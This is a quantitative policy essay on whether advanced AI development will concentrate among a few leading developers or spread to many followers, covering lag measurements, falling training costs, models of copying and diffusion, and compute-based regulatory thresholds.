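In cyber tests, the leading models can be far ahead of their followers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target program about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

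Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, taking over a small, weakly defended network without human help. Only four publicly released closed models had done this in earlier tests. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the models their initial access to it. So more models can gain a particular dangerous skill even while the leaders remain well ahead.

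### How often the lead changes

The lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Among the models Epoch AI had scored by October 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in June 2024, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

If one company's advantage had already been compounding too fast for rivals to catch up, it should have kept the lead longer. But a frontier training run can take more than seven weeks, so a company that regains the lead usually started training its new model before it fell behind. The changes in the lead partly reflect the order in which several nearly equal companies happen to release their models. They also provide no evidence about internal models.

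According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. In that time, a few companies have kept overtaking one another while a larger group has stayed some months behind them. Neither prediction describes this well. One is that the leading group will shrink to one or two companies, and the other is that the followers will join it or come close.

### The lag while automation was rising

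The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose sharply between March and August 2026, and METR estimated that the company had doubled its pace as of October. Most measurements of the lag date from before these changes or early in them. Even Epoch AI's October figure for cyber skills compares GLM-5.3 with closed models from about February or earlier. If followers stay four to eight months behind, they will not match the leaders' models from this autumn until the first half of 2027. Because the lag is measured by how long followers take to match earlier models, it cannot show until then whether automation has left them further behind.

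If the lag is still four months then, it would fit both concentration and spread. Those who expect frontier development to concentrate could argue that the capability gap has grown because the leaders achieve more in four months than they used to, while those who expect it to spread could argue that followers still copy each advance within four months, however fast the leaders move. The lag could also hold steady because two forces offset each other, if a shortage of chips held followers back by about as much as distillation helped them.

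It would be more informative to see how the lag responds when followers lose one of these inputs. If Anthropic's new defences stopped most distillation and the lag stayed the same, distillation had not mattered much. If the lag grew, followers had depended on it, and leaders could pull away by protecting their models. But the American government tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any change.

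## The falling cost of reaching a given capability

A follower can also match a given model by waiting. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and chips keep getting cheaper, so it costs less each year to reach any fixed level of capability. The computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

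### Where the savings come from

Cheaper hardware accounts for less of the fall in cost than better algorithms do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly triples. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

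The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Training data, however, has changed a great deal, because developers now filter it heavily, aim it at the tasks they care about, and add examples written by other models.

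Distillation alone can save a lot of computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the computing. Figures like this usually leave out the cost of training the teacher, so a capability gets cheaper partly because someone else has already paid to train a model that has it.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate is based on about 230 language models and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

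Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They combine the scores into a single capability number, C, and relate it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same capability C with less computation F. The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, which gives an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k. Llama 3.1 gives a yearly factor of 20, which the paper treats as suspect, while the other two families give 5 and 4.

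The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher measured how fast the least training compute that any model had used to reach that score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold.

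| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training for a given capability, without distilled models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least training compute for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

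The estimates differ partly because Scher measures how fast a known capability gets cheaper, or catch-up. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leaders' outputs and already know that the result is possible. Scher's data also include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues exclude. The catch-up rate better indicates how many developers can reach a known capability, and for that purpose threefold is probably too low.

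Sixtyfold is probably too high, at least over several years. One of the scores that raised the average had a yearly rate of about 30,000-fold, calculated from six models released within seven months. Grok 3 was the first of the six, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less estimated training compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. When a commenter objected that the results depended on a few inefficient models, he removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

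Scher also predicted that by September 2026 someone would reach 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with a twentieth of the compute DeepSeek had used for a similar score. DeepSeek had trained a model that scored about 66 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index so much that Fable 5.2, one of the best models available, scores only 65, so current scores cannot be used to check the prediction.

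The lower estimates are also open to doubt. Epoch AI warns that some of the statistical models assume all developers have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rates much too high or too low, and that in one case the true rate is perhaps nine times lower than estimated.

### One capability, three years later

Suppose a capability took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and $100 million to train. That is about the scale of GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. The table shows what the same capability would take three years later if a dollar also bought 1.3 times as many operations each year. The last column assumes that 20 organisations could have paid the original price, and that halving the cost doubles the number that can pay. (None of the sources makes this calculation.)

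| Yearly fall in computation | Computation needed | Cost of the training run | Organisations able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | $1.7 million | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | $210,000 | 9,500 |
| 60-fold | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | $210 | Over 9 million, including individuals |

At 60-fold a year, a hobbyist could afford the run, which would use about as much computation as DeepMind needed for its first AlphaFold. Scher's own data suggest a much slower fall for this capability. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the computation needed to score 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, the run would cost about $72,000 after three years.

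These costs cover only the final training run. If a developer spent nine times as much on experiments as on the final run, the ratio at OpenAI in 2024, the total in the first row would be $17 million and only about 120 organisations could afford it. A follower repeating a known result should need fewer experiments, but it would still have to pay for staff and data. Fewer organisations will train a model with three-year-old capabilities than could afford to, because many would rather rent a better one.

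### Cheaper access and higher performance

Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a fixed capability the access effect, and it lets smaller developers reach the old frontier. The same improvement also lets a developer with a fixed budget train a better model than before, which is the performance effect. The largest spenders advance the frontier this way.

In the equation from Ho and colleagues, the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability C is e^((C−b)/k), which falls as better methods raise b. If two developers use the same methods, the difference between their capabilities is k ln(F₁/F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their training compute. This difference does not depend on b, so better methods reduce the compute both developers need to reach an old capability without changing the lead of the one that trains with more compute.

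On the paper's scale, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 points, slightly more than the difference between o1 and GPT-5. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 points a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute but all of its methods would therefore be about eight months behind.

Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of developer: large companies, smaller companies, and individuals or academic groups. Suppose they can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 respectively on a training run, and that some capability costs $100 million today. If the cost falls 3.9-fold a year (threefold from algorithms and 1.3-fold from hardware), the smaller company can afford it after 3.4 years and the individual or academic group after 6.8. But by the time the smaller company can afford it, the large company can use its $100 million to train a model that would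 cost $10 billion with today's methods and chips. The large company therefore stays at the frontier even though more developers have the original capability.

Large companies have also been raising their budgets. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a follower whose budget stays the same falls further behind even if it has every new method.

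The largest spenders' lead shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Software for reading handwritten digits was over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, and later improvements hardly mattered. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up in fields like this. But in a contest like financial trading, whoever has the best model may win most of the rewards, even if that model is only slightly better. AI research does not seem close to a ceiling, and developers compete for customers and investors, so the largest spenders have good reason to keep spending.

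### If automated research triples the pace

If automated research let developers make three years of efficiency gains every year, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to 27-fold. The capability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need 7 × 10^23 after one year instead of three, and about 10^21 after three years. With the same hardware gains as before, the final training run would cost about $2,300 after three years. The company with $1 million would wait 16 months to afford it instead of 3.4 years, and the individual with $10,000 would wait about two and a half years instead of nearly seven.

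Tripling is less extreme than some forecasts. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and the doubling applied equally to efficiency, a threefold efficiency gain would already have become ninefold there. Chan and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up possible, which would turn a threefold gain into a gain of about 59,000-fold, a rate that could not continue for long.

These savings reach everyone only if the new methods do. If the methods spread at once, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would stay 0.39 points behind on Ho and colleagues' scale, but its lag would fall from about eight months to four, because the frontier would rise twice as fast (only the part of the rise that comes from better methods would triple). If the leader kept the extra gains to itself, it would be nine times as efficient as the follower after one year, and the follower's tenfold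 shortage of compute would be equivalent to a ninetyfold one. Automation can therefore shorten or lengthen a follower's lag, depending on how much the leader can keep secret.

Leaders already publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably use them more cheaply than outside customers can. Past catch-up rates already include the effects of the leaders' secrecy, but they also depended on employees changing companies and leaders selling access to their best models. Automation could reduce both.

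If data matters more than algorithms, a leading developer may find it harder to keep its secrets, because competitors can train on the answers it sells even if it hides its training code.

The savings may also be smaller for developers with little computing power, since Gundlach and colleagues found that methods such as the Transformer save more in large training runs. Ho and colleagues assume in their estimates that the saving is the same at every scale. If it is not, the smallest figures in the three-year example are too low. Because the savings may depend on scale, Epoch AI thinks automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could find it hard to speed up these gains, unless they can do so by improving the data.

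### Training a model and running it

A model that is cheaper to train can still be more expensive to use. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. It costs about the same per token but generates many more tokens per answer, so it is more expensive to use.

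The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a completed task. If the price per token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. The price per token is least reliable as a guide for agents, which work through a task in many steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents cost far more than coding chats, mainly because they keep rereading accumulated material. The cost also varies widely between attempts at the same task.

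Scher calculates that the price per token of models at a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's index fell by a median of 37-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how many tokens each model used on a benchmark, multiplying that number by the lowest available price. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, it finds that the cost of reaching a given score fell only five- to tenfold a year.

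*The Price of Progress* attributes about threefold of the fall in the cost of running models of a given capability to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this threefold figure alongside Epoch AI's estimate that training compute needs halve every eight months and Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year. The numbers are similar, but Epoch AI's is about training models and the threefold figure is about running them, so they do not confirm each other.

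Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending on running the models. Running costs therefore also have an access effect, in that last year's ability gets cheaper, and a performance effect, in that using the best model available can cost more than ever. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one set of puzzles.

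Evidence from 2026 suggests that buyers have gained less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of the same model fell only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the better models on sale, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The data do not establish any fall in the price per completed task. The paper's August version claimed that this price had stopped falling, but the November revision no longer makes that claim.

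A 40% fall is far less than the fivefold fall at the bottom of the range in *The Price of Progress*. This may be partly because that paper follows the models with the best combination of price and performance, and its estimates are nearly half as large when it includes all models. A follower that wants a particular capability can look for the cheapest model that has it, so the faster rate is probably closer to what a careful buyer would get.

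The average price American businesses paid also fell, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by September, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Fortune (2026). Some of this drop probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

Running costs matter most to a developer that wants AI systems to do its research, because it pays for training once but for every task its automated researchers attempt. If the leader's newer model solves harder research problems by using more tokens, a follower will need more computing power to match that work, even if each token costs less than before.

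## What happens when compounding and copying act together

A follower does its own research and copies the leader's, while the leader keeps advancing. Whether the follower falls further behind depends on how fast each of these happens. Several researchers have built models that combine all three, and their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about copying.

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* shows how much that assumption matters. In his model, an AI project can buy hardware from anyone but has to develop its own algorithms. If developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble an up-to-date system whenever it would be profitable, so a single winner is unlikely. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the first could get far ahead of the second. Real developers fall between these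 cases because their methods leak gradually.

### Where the gap settles

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives leakage a speed. The follower's own research advances at speed a, and copying closes a fixed share, d, of the capability gap, G, each month. Gan built the model to study agreements to pause AI development, but the equation fits any leader and follower:

follower's speed = a + dG

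Suppose the leader advances at a constant speed, v. Each month the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + dG. While the gap is small there is little to copy, so a faster leader pulls away. As the gap grows, the follower has more to copy and speeds up, until it moves as fast as the leader. The gap then stays at

G* = (v − a)/d

A gap that starts larger than this shrinks towards it. If a is greater than v, the formula gives a negative number, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

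Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the calendar lag, (1 − a/v)/d. For a given d, the lag depends only on the ratio of the follower's research speed to the leader's. It cannot settle above 1/d, the lag of a follower that does no research and only copies. Without copying, a follower with slower research would fall further behind every month.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers, which do not come from Gan's paper. Speeds are in points of capability a month.

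| Case | v | a | d | Resting gap | Resting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 points | 7.5 months |
| Both developers' research is ten times as fast | 40 | 10 | 0.1 | 300 points | 7.5 months |
| Only the leader's research is ten times as fast | 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 390 points | 9.75 months |
| Research and copying are all ten times as fast | 40 | 10 | 1 | 30 points | 0.75 months |
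| Research is ten times as fast and copying half as fast | 40 | 10 | 0.05 | 600 points | 15 months |

If automation speeds up research but not copying, the gap grows tenfold and the lag stays the same. If copying speeds up as much as research, the gap returns to 30 points and the follower is only three weeks behind. Which of the two predictions is right therefore depends on which of the three terms automation speeds up most.

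The third and fifth rows show that a leader extends its lead more by becoming half as easy to copy than by keeping the whole speed-up to itself. Keeping the speed-up lengthens the follower's lag by less than a third, because the follower still copies a tenth of a growing gap each month. Halving the ease of copying doubles the lag, even though the follower's research has sped up as much as the leader's.

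The gap takes time to settle, and until then the lag can mislead. In the second row, both developers speed up on the same day, when the follower is 7.5 months behind. The follower quickly passes through levels that the leader had passed slowly, and after two months its lag is only about 2 months. By then it has reached the levels that the leader passed at the new speed, so the lag starts to grow again, to 5.5 months after a year and 6.9 after two. Anyone who measured the lag in the second month would conclude that followers were catching up, although the gap had already grown from 30 points to almost 80.

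### Whether copying would keep up

Gan's own model is closest to the second row. As AI systems improve, they make both developers' research effort up to ten times as productive, but d does not change. Keeping d fixed may be too pessimistic about followers, since agents should be able to rebuild known methods faster than people can.

A tenfold rise in d seems too optimistic, though. In the equation, the follower benefits from copying at once, but Epoch AI estimates that it would first need about three months to train a model. If training still took that long, the follower would stay at least three months behind on everything it copied. At 40 points a month, that is a gap of at least 120 points instead of 30. To bring the gap back to 30 points, automation would have to shorten training as well as speed up the rest of the work.

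The larger uncertainty is whether copying still closes the same share of the gap when the gap is very large. At 300 points, the follower in the second row has to gain 30 points a month by copying, ten times as many as before. That might be possible, since the follower can learn more from a much better model and there is more to steal. But it has a limited number of chips to train on and can collect only a limited number of answers before the leader notices. Suppose it can never gain more than 10 points a month by copying. Its total speed is then 20 points a month against the leader's 40, and it falls another half a month behind every month. The lag then grows without limit, which leads to the concentration that the first prediction describes.

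### What the calibration rests on

To put numbers into the equation, Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. These two figures imply how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

In the first row of the table, the follower moves at 4 points a month, 1 from research and 3 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower does not close the 30 points in 7.5 months, because it has less to copy as it gets closer, and by the end it moves at barely more than 1 point a month. The time it needs is

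T = ln(1 + u)/d

where u is the ratio of copying to research at the moment the leader stops. With u at 3 and d at 0.1, T is 13.9 months. The more a follower relies on copying, the longer T is compared with its lag. A follower that only copied would never quite draw level, and one that copied nothing would need exactly as long as its lag, if its research kept a constant speed.

When the catch-up time is twice the lag, about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the share is 81% at the start, and copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The share is sensitive to the assumed lag. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, the simpler formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

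Both inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as judgments in a worked example, so the result is not a measurement. The real lag may well be near six months, but no leading developer has stopped long enough for anyone to observe how long catching up takes.

The calibration also has the follower's research running at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles its output, so this is the pace of a developer with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A leader could cut research from half of its computing power to under 1% and still never be overtaken. Epoch AI's comparison of spending suggests that the follower has closer to a tenth of the leader's computing power. Under Gan's assumptions, about 55% of such a follower's progress would come from copying if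 it were six months behind. Judging by the paper's alternative cases, it would take 7.6 to 9.1 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing.

Measuring the lag more precisely would not settle this, because different mixes of research and copying can produce the same lag. At constant speeds, a follower would trail by about six months if it did half as much research as the leader and closed 8% of the gap each month by copying, or if it did no research and closed 17%. These two followers would respond very differently to automation and secrecy. If they could no longer copy the leader, the first would keep moving at half the leader's speed and the second would stop.

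### When economic growth adds to the lead

Gan fixes how fast each developer's computing power grows, so the leader cannot use higher income to buy more chips. Sytsma (2026) removes that limit in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using a model for RAND, an American research organisation. He models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, to examine when an early lead becomes one that the follower cannot undo.

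It tracks gaps in the quality of AI technology (X), in how widely each bloc uses AI (Z), and in hardware (H). The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader starts with a head start that lasts between three months and two years. After the head start fades, the gaps change as follows, where Y is the gap in income:

dX/dt = λ₁X + βZ

dZ/dt = λ₂Z + ρX

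dH/dt = λ₃H + μY

The three λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. If λ₁ is negative, technology spreads and the gap closes. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely yields experience that improves it (β), people find more uses for better AI (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the hardware gap limits the leader's gains.

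A lead can therefore grow even if technology spreads to the follower. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂, that is, when use and quality reinforce each other faster than diffusion erodes both gaps. If hardware is scarce, it grows when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ), and the leader grows by reinvesting its income in chips. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for dominance.

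No one knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table combines the results for all lengths of head start.

| Result after 20 years | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The gap is of the kind that closes | 21% |
| The gap is of the kind that grows, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
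| At least 100 times the follower's income, with an intelligence explosion | 49% |
| At least 100 times, through reinvestment in hardware | 2% |
| At least 100 times, through wider use alone | Under 0.1% |

In the second group, the leader's income averages only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, so the gap often grows very slowly. A longer head start hardly changes how many gaps close. It mainly raises the share that reach 100-fold, from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one, if investment responds quickly.

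These shares depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they should not be treated as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which guaranteed an intelligence explosion in five-eighths of the simulations, and in this model a positive λ₁ always makes the gap grow. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without an intelligence explosion, more than half converged and about 5% reached a 100-fold gap. Dominance is therefore possible in the model without an intelligence explosion, but dominance on that scale is rare.

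The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. It starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automation would make software progress three to six times as fast. After allowing for diffusion, Sytsma calculates that the leader's technology would gain about 0.5 a year on the follower's, in logarithms. That figure is a speed, but the equation treats it as a rate of feedback and multiplies it by the gap. If the leader instead gained a constant 0.5 a year while diffusion closed 15% of the gap a year, the gap would settle at 3.3, or about 28-fold. That lead would still be enormous, but finite, as in Gan's equation. Sytsma acknowledges a related point in a footnote, which says that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap becomes very large but doesn't grow without limit.

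Without an intelligence explosion, the follower also has a better chance of stopping the leader. Sytsma tested a package of measures that included controls on advanced chips. The measures began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, they prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 68% of those without one.

### Two very different speeds of diffusion

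Gan and Sytsma both let diffusion close a fixed share of the technology gap, but at very different rates. Gan's 10.6% a month is equivalent to a rate of 1.28 a year, which would close half the gap in six and a half months if nothing reopened it. Sytsma's fastest rate, 0.30 a year, would take more than two years. Sytsma's central rate of 0.15 comes from how quickly past research and development lost its value.

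Swapping one rate for the other can reverse the result. Take the case with plentiful hardware and set β and ρ to 0.5 and λ₂ to −0.225, the middle of their ranges. With λ₁ at −0.15, βρ is 0.25 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.03, so the lead grows. With Gan's rate, λ₁λ₂ is 0.29 and the lead fades. (Neither paper makes this comparison.)

Gan's rate applies to AI capability, while Sytsma's applies to the technology of a whole economy, where people must also learn to use what they copy. The faster rate seems more accurate for estimating the number of frontier developers, because open models have matched closed ones within months. Automation could still slow diffusion by making secrets easier to keep.

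### When sharing speeds up the whole group

In both of those models, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models it as flowing between all developers. The paper starts with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the extra research productivity from an improvement in AI, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size and the effect grows, while below 1 the effect dies out.

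For a group of developers, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a table, or matrix, whose entries give the effect of one developer's improvement on another's later research. The matrix's spectral radius, a single number calculated from it, serves as the reproduction number for the whole group. It can exceed 1 even if every developer's own number is below 1.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two developers each have a number of 0.7, so an improvement of size 1 that stays with either of them leads to 0.7, then 0.49, and eventually fades away. Now suppose each also gains 0.5 for each unit of improvement the other makes. An improvement of size 1 at the first developer then leads to 0.7 there and 0.5 at the second, for a total of 1.2. The total is 1.44 in the next round and keeps growing by a fifth each time, so sharing has made the pair self-amplifying. Sharing also keeps the two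 developers close, because the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04.

This works only if knowledge flows both ways. If the second developer copies the first but gives nothing back, the total reaches 1.2, stays near that for one more round and then falls toward zero. Distillation from closed models is mostly one-way copying, so it helps followers catch up without making the group self-amplifying. Open publication can do both, because when DeepSeek publishes a technique for saving memory, American companies can use it too.

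Burtsev compares how long three imaginary groups take to reach general human-level AI and then a much higher level. The closed laboratories share little, and the leader's own reproduction number is exactly 1. They reach the first level in 10.4 years and the second 6.1 years later, and the gap between them gradually widens. In the open group, every developer's reproduction number is below 1, but they share a great deal. They reach the first level in 9.8 years and the second only 2.8 years later, although they put in 20% less effort. The rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories but share slowly and unequally. They reach the first level soonest, in 9.0 years, and the second 4.4 years later.

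The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the strategic parameters for illustration and did not estimate them. The comparison does show that secrecy has a drawback for the leader, which may lose the improvements it would have received back if it had kept sharing. It would lose a lot if its rivals are nearly as good and would stop sharing in return, but little if they are far behind or publish their work anyway, as many Chinese developers do. A leader would therefore have less reason to share as it pulled ahead.

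Followers that share among themselves could also become self-amplifying without the leader. They still might not catch up, because they are short of chips, and in Burtsev's equations the effect builds more slowly when research is slow. But counting only each follower's own resources may understate what the group can do.

### A narrow frontier with many followers

None of the three models predicts how many developers there will be. Gan and Sytsma each assume one leader and one follower, and Burtsev's groups have only a few members. But Gan's equation can be applied to several followers if each copies only from the leader. The next table applies it this way with invented numbers, keeping d at 0.1 for everyone. In this example, automation makes all research ten times as fast and leaves copying unchanged.

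| Developer | Research speed before automation | Gap before | Gap after | Lag, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Close rival | 3.6 | 4 | 40 | 1 month |
| Second rival | 3 | 10 | 100 | 2.5 months |
| Follower with few chips | 1 | 30 | 300 | 7.5 months |
| Follower that only copies | 0 | 40 | 400 | 10 months |

If the frontier includes every developer within 50 points of the leader, it shrinks from five developers to two after automation. But all five still reach each new level within ten months of the leader, including the one that does no research. Twenty more developers like that one would do the same if they could pay for the training.

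Both predictions are then partly right, depending on whether one counts the developers at the frontier or those that have reached a fixed capability. Someone who defined the frontier as every developer within three months of the leader would count three both before and after, and might not notice any change.

The number of developers at the frontier and the number following behind depend on different forces. A rival stays at the frontier only if its research is nearly as fast as the leader's, which depends on chips and therefore on money, so the reinvestment in Sytsma's model matters most here. If the leader used its income to outspend the close rival until the rival's research was only a quarter as fast, the rival's lag would grow from 1 month to 7.5 months, and it would join the followers. Under Gan's equation, no amount of outspending could push the rival more than ten months behind.

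The leader could leave its followers behind only by making copying harder, for instance by keeping its models off the market, or by buying so many chips that followers could no longer train what they had copied. In the second case, spending on chips would reduce the number of followers as well as the number of developers at the frontier. If d fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the limit on the lag would rise from 10 months to 50. At ten times the old pace, a 50-month lag would equal more than 40 years of progress at the speed before automation.

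The mixed outcome could also give way to the second prediction. If the leader's progress slowed, because ideas ran out or because a government restrained it, the resting gaps would shrink and the followers would close in on it one after another, starting with those whose own research was fastest. Developers that mainly copied would slow down as they approached because they would have less left to copy.

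## What many capable developers would do to international rules

If a couple of developers stay at the frontier while dozens more reach the same capability levels within months, the number of developers a rule covers depends heavily on what triggers its coverage. No global treaty limits AI development yet, so the best evidence on triggers comes from the European Union's AI Act and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. The state laws already reach developers abroad because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

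### How current laws choose whom to cover

All four laws use training compute. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the AI Act's rule for classifying models, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a model trained with more has "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, and only a handful of companies made such models.

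California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The law counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York has since amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). It also requires yearly independent audits from 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety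 and transparency standards* (2026)).

Training compute is a convenient measure for lawmakers. California's Department of Technology must review the legal definitions every year and consider whether developers can apply a test before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so they can predict which side of a compute threshold they will fall on. The AI Act relies on the same reasoning, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

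Proposed treaties would limit development itself. MIRI drafted one in 2025, and Chan and colleagues cite the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) when they discuss how to verify agreements to control the pace of AI progress. A limit needs a more reliable trigger than a reporting duty does, because a developer that the trigger misses may build what the treaty was meant to prevent, rather than just leave a regulator less informed.

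### The frontier or a fixed level

The stronger oversight that Chan and colleagues suggest could apply at the frontier or above a fixed level of AI research capability. Existing laws tend to target the frontier. The Commission must change the AI Act's thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and California's yearly review is meant to keep its law's definitions at the frontier.

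California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But it also found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

The example of five invented developers from the last section shows how quickly that could happen. After automation, the leader and its close rival are within 50 points of each other, and the other three trail by 2.5, 7.5 and 10 months. Suppose twenty more developers only copy and also trail by 10 months. The table starts when the leader reaches a dangerous level.

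| Months since the leader reached the level | Developers a frontier rule covers | Developers a fixed-level rule covers | Developers above the level that the frontier rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 25 | 23 |

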